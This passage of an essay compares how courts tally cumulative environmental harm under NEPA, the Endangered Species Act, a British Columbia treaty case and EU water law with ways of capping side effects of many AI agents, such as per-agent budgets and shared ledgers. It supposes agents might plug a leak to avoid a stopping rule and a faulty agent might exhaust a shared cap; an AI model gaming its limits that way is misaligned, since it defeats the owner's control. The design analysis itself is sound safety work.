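The majority gave three main reasons for a narrow scope. First, because NEPA does not dictate what agencies decide, a gap in an impact statement matters only if it makes the final decision unreasonable. Second, an agency knows more than a judge about how far a useful study should reach, and may draw a "manageable line" around the project. Third, a railway regulator can't control drilling or refining, which other officials regulate. The majority also blamed decades of demanding judicial review for delays to construction.

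A project's effect may still count if it appears far away or years later, as when polluted runoff travels down a river. But an agency may leave out the effects of another project that is separate in time or place. Xuereb reports that the Court also gave agencies wide latitude in deciding how far to consider cumulative effects.

Xuereb argues that narrower reviews shift the costs of development onto the public instead of reducing them, and cites a study that found only about one in 450 decisions under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) goes to court. Critics of the act reply that lawsuits are concentrated where they do the most harm, since about 30% of projects that need a full impact statement are litigated and these statements have taken 4.5 years on average.

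The majority's argument is weak because separate reviews produce a total only if somebody combines them. One agency can study the railway, another the wells and a third the refinery, and each can find its own part acceptable. The argument is right, though, that the railway regulator is badly placed to combine the reviews, since it would have to forecast other people's decisions and could do little about them.

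A narrow scope also determines only whose actions to count. As with the dams, it does not justify ignoring the damage earlier projects have already done to the place.

Courts have since used the decision mostly to defer to agencies. In August 2025, in *Sierra Club v. FERC*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the approval of a 1,000-foot gas pipeline at the Mexican border, although the regulator had not studied the effects of the 157-mile pipeline that would feed it. But two weeks after *Seven County*, the Ninth Circuit found that the Bureau of Land Management had not properly explained its choice among alternatives for Willow, a large oil project in Alaska. The court sent the decision back to the bureau but left the approval in force.

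### Habitat "as a whole"

The Endangered Species Act sets a limit on harm, so how officials add up losses can decide whether a project goes ahead. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. U.S. Department of the Interior* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered six changes that the two federal wildlife services had made to their rules in 2019 and 2024. Judge Jon Tigar struck down four of them on March 30, 2026.

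The most relevant change concerned critical habitat, which federal agencies may not destroy or adversely modify. Since 2019, damage had counted only if it appreciably reduced the value of the habitat "as a whole". One witness said officials had disregarded a drainage project's harm to 19.37 miles of Gulf sturgeon habitat because those miles were only 3.9% of the total, and the government did not dispute this account.

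The total was therefore about 497 miles. Twenty-five projects of that size, each on a different stretch, would damage about 97% of the total. Officials could still dismiss each project because it would damage only 3.9%.

The government argued that the act protects species rather than individual animals, so officials should assess habitat as a unit. Judge Tigar replied that harm to a small part of a habitat is still harm to the habitat. A small stretch may also be the only place where a species breeds. He thought the phrase allowed the piecemeal losses that the Ninth Circuit had warned about in the salmon litigation.

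He described the ban on adverse modification as absolute, but the older definition he reinstated still covers only damage that "appreciably diminishes" the habitat's value. Officials can no longer use the words "as a whole" to make a local loss look small, but they still have to decide when a loss is appreciable.

AI researchers face the same choice of denominator. If an attainable utility measure averaged over 497 auxiliary goals, one for each mile of river, the complete loss of 19 miles would register as a deviation of about 0.04. A designer could instead penalize the largest loss on any single goal. That would protect a breeding ground, but it would also make the agent react to trivial losses.

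The other three rejected changes also affect the total:

- The services had counted an effect only if it was "reasonably certain to occur". The act asks whether harm is likely, which the judge read as a lower standard. Many effects that are each likely but uncertain could have dropped out of the sum.
- The services had accepted promises to reduce or offset harm without binding plans. A project could then subtract a benefit that might never arrive.
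- The services had dropped their own duty to ask for a new review when, for example, a project harmed more animals than predicted. The judge found that they had not given an adequate reason.

The rejected definition of effects also included only consequences that would not occur "but for" the action. If two wells could each dry up a spring on their own, neither would count as affecting it under that test. Judge Tigar threw out the definition because of its certainty requirement, so he did not resolve this problem. He noted that judges in the Willow case had written competing opinions about the role of but-for causation.

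The ruling may not last. *Endangered Species Act Evolving* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service had proposed to reinstate the rejected consultation rules and expected to publish a final version by the end of 2026. These rules cover only federal agencies' decisions. Many small losses come from private landowners, and in July 2026 the services rescinded the definition of "harm" under which serious habitat damage could count as illegally harming an animal.

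### A treaty breached one permit at a time

In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), a Canadian court ruled on the combined effect of many industrial projects. The Blueberry River First Nations live in northeastern British Columbia, under a treaty that promised they could continue to hunt, fish and trap. Over decades the province approved roads, wells, pipelines and logging there, usually one permit at a time. By the time of the trial, 85% of the area in dispute lay within 250 meters of an industrial disturbance, and 91% within 500 meters.

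The province argued that it would breach the treaty only if no meaningful right to hunt, fish or trap remained. Justice Emily Burke asked instead whether development had significantly or meaningfully diminished those rights, and found that it had. She didn't need to identify which permit had tipped the total into a breach. She barred the province from authorizing further activities that would add to the breach, but suspended that order for six months so that the two sides could negotiate.

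Measuring distance from a disturbance captures effects that a sum of cleared land would miss. A road 10 meters wide covers 1 hectare per kilometer, but the land within 250 meters of its center covers 50. A second, parallel road 100 meters away adds only 10 hectares to that zone. A reviewer who compared the land with and without each road would find two effects of 10 hectares each, although removing both roads would reduce the zone by 60.

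The two sides reached a longer-term agreement in January 2023. It included a restoration fund of C$200 million and a limit of 750 hectares a year on new disturbance from oil and gas. Companies now share that limit, so a permit for one leaves less for the others.

Justice Burke could avoid dividing the blame among companies because the province had approved all their projects. An organization that deploys a hundred AI agents is in a similar position to the province. It may be impossible to say which agent caused a loss, but the organization chose to run all of them and can run fewer.

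### When has a river deteriorated?

The European Union's water law uses thresholds to sort the ecological condition of rivers and lakes into five classes, from high to bad. It assesses separate quality elements, such as fish and water plants, and the worst element generally determines the class of the whole water body.

German authorities had approved dredging in the river Weser so that larger ships could reach its ports. An environmental group sued, and a German court asked the EU's Court of Justice what counts as deterioration. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that a water body deteriorates as soon as one quality element falls by a class, even if the overall class stays the same. If an element is already in the lowest class, any further decline counts. Governments must refuse a project that would cause deterioration unless it qualifies for an exemption.

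Judging each element separately prevents healthy plants from hiding a collapse in fish. But it still misses small losses that don't change an element's class. Suppose fish score 79 on an invented scale where "good" runs from 60 to 80, and each of five projects lowers the score by 4. The first four bring it down to 63, which is still "good". The fifth would bring it to 59, so officials must refuse it even though it does no more damage than the others, which gives developers a reason to apply early.

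The rule for the lowest class could be useful for AI agents. A designer could forbid an agent from causing any further loss once an archive falls below a critical size. This would protect the last records, which a stepwise penalty leaves exposed.

### Budgets and caps for groups of agents

Suppose 50 agents work with the archive of 1,000 records, and its owner will tolerate the loss of 100. A limit of one record per action doesn't cap the total loss, since the agents can take any number of actions. A lifetime budget of 30 records per agent would allow 1,500 deletions in total, more than the archive holds. To keep the loss within 100, the owner would have to limit every agent to two deletions, even though some need none and others need ten.

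A shared cap of 100 deleted records lets the agents that need more use what the others leave, but every agent must check a common ledger. If five deletions remain and two agents check the balance at the same moment, each may delete five records, which would exceed the cap. The ledger therefore has to reserve an allowance before an agent acts and release whatever the agent does not use.

| Rule | What it controls | Main weakness |
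|---|---|---|
| Limit on each step | The size of one action | Many small actions can pass |
| Penalty on each step | How costly each loss is to the agent | The agent continues while the reward is higher |
| Lifetime budget for each agent | One agent's total | The combined total grows with each new agent |
| Shared cap | The total for the whole group | A few agents can use it up |

One faulty agent could use the whole cap and stop the other 49 from working. The owner could prevent this by giving each agent a smaller limit within the shared cap, and could also reserve some of the cap for urgent work. Without such rules, the cap goes to whichever agents act first, as with early applicants on a European river.

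The owner must also decide what to count in the ledger. Chen's insurance proposal adds up tolls, each of which compares one action with its safe default. If the defaults are closed valves, two agents with redundant valves could each have a toll of zero, so a shared budget of tolls would stay untouched while the tank drained. A flow meter on each valve would record the water that passed through it without needing a counterfactual. Metering works for water, deleted files and money, but not for harm that no single agent visibly carries out, such as a customer leaving after a dozen agents have each sent one annoying email. To measure such harm, the owner needs joint removal, perhaps by keeping all the agents away from some customers and comparing the results.

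A limit on the state of the resource, such as a rule that the agents must stop when the tank falls to 50 units, would be simpler than a ledger. But the leak alone would drain the tank to that level in 25 hours, so the agents would have an incentive to plug it so that they could keep working, as they would with a starting-state baseline.

Whoever controls a resource is usually best placed to track the total effect on it. Chen suggests treating everything under common control as one account. That would cover one company's agents, but a public database may receive requests from the agents of a thousand companies, and it could fail even if each company kept within its own budget. The database's owner sees all the requests and can limit their total, much as British Columbia now limits total new disturbance by all the oil and gas companies in the treaty area.
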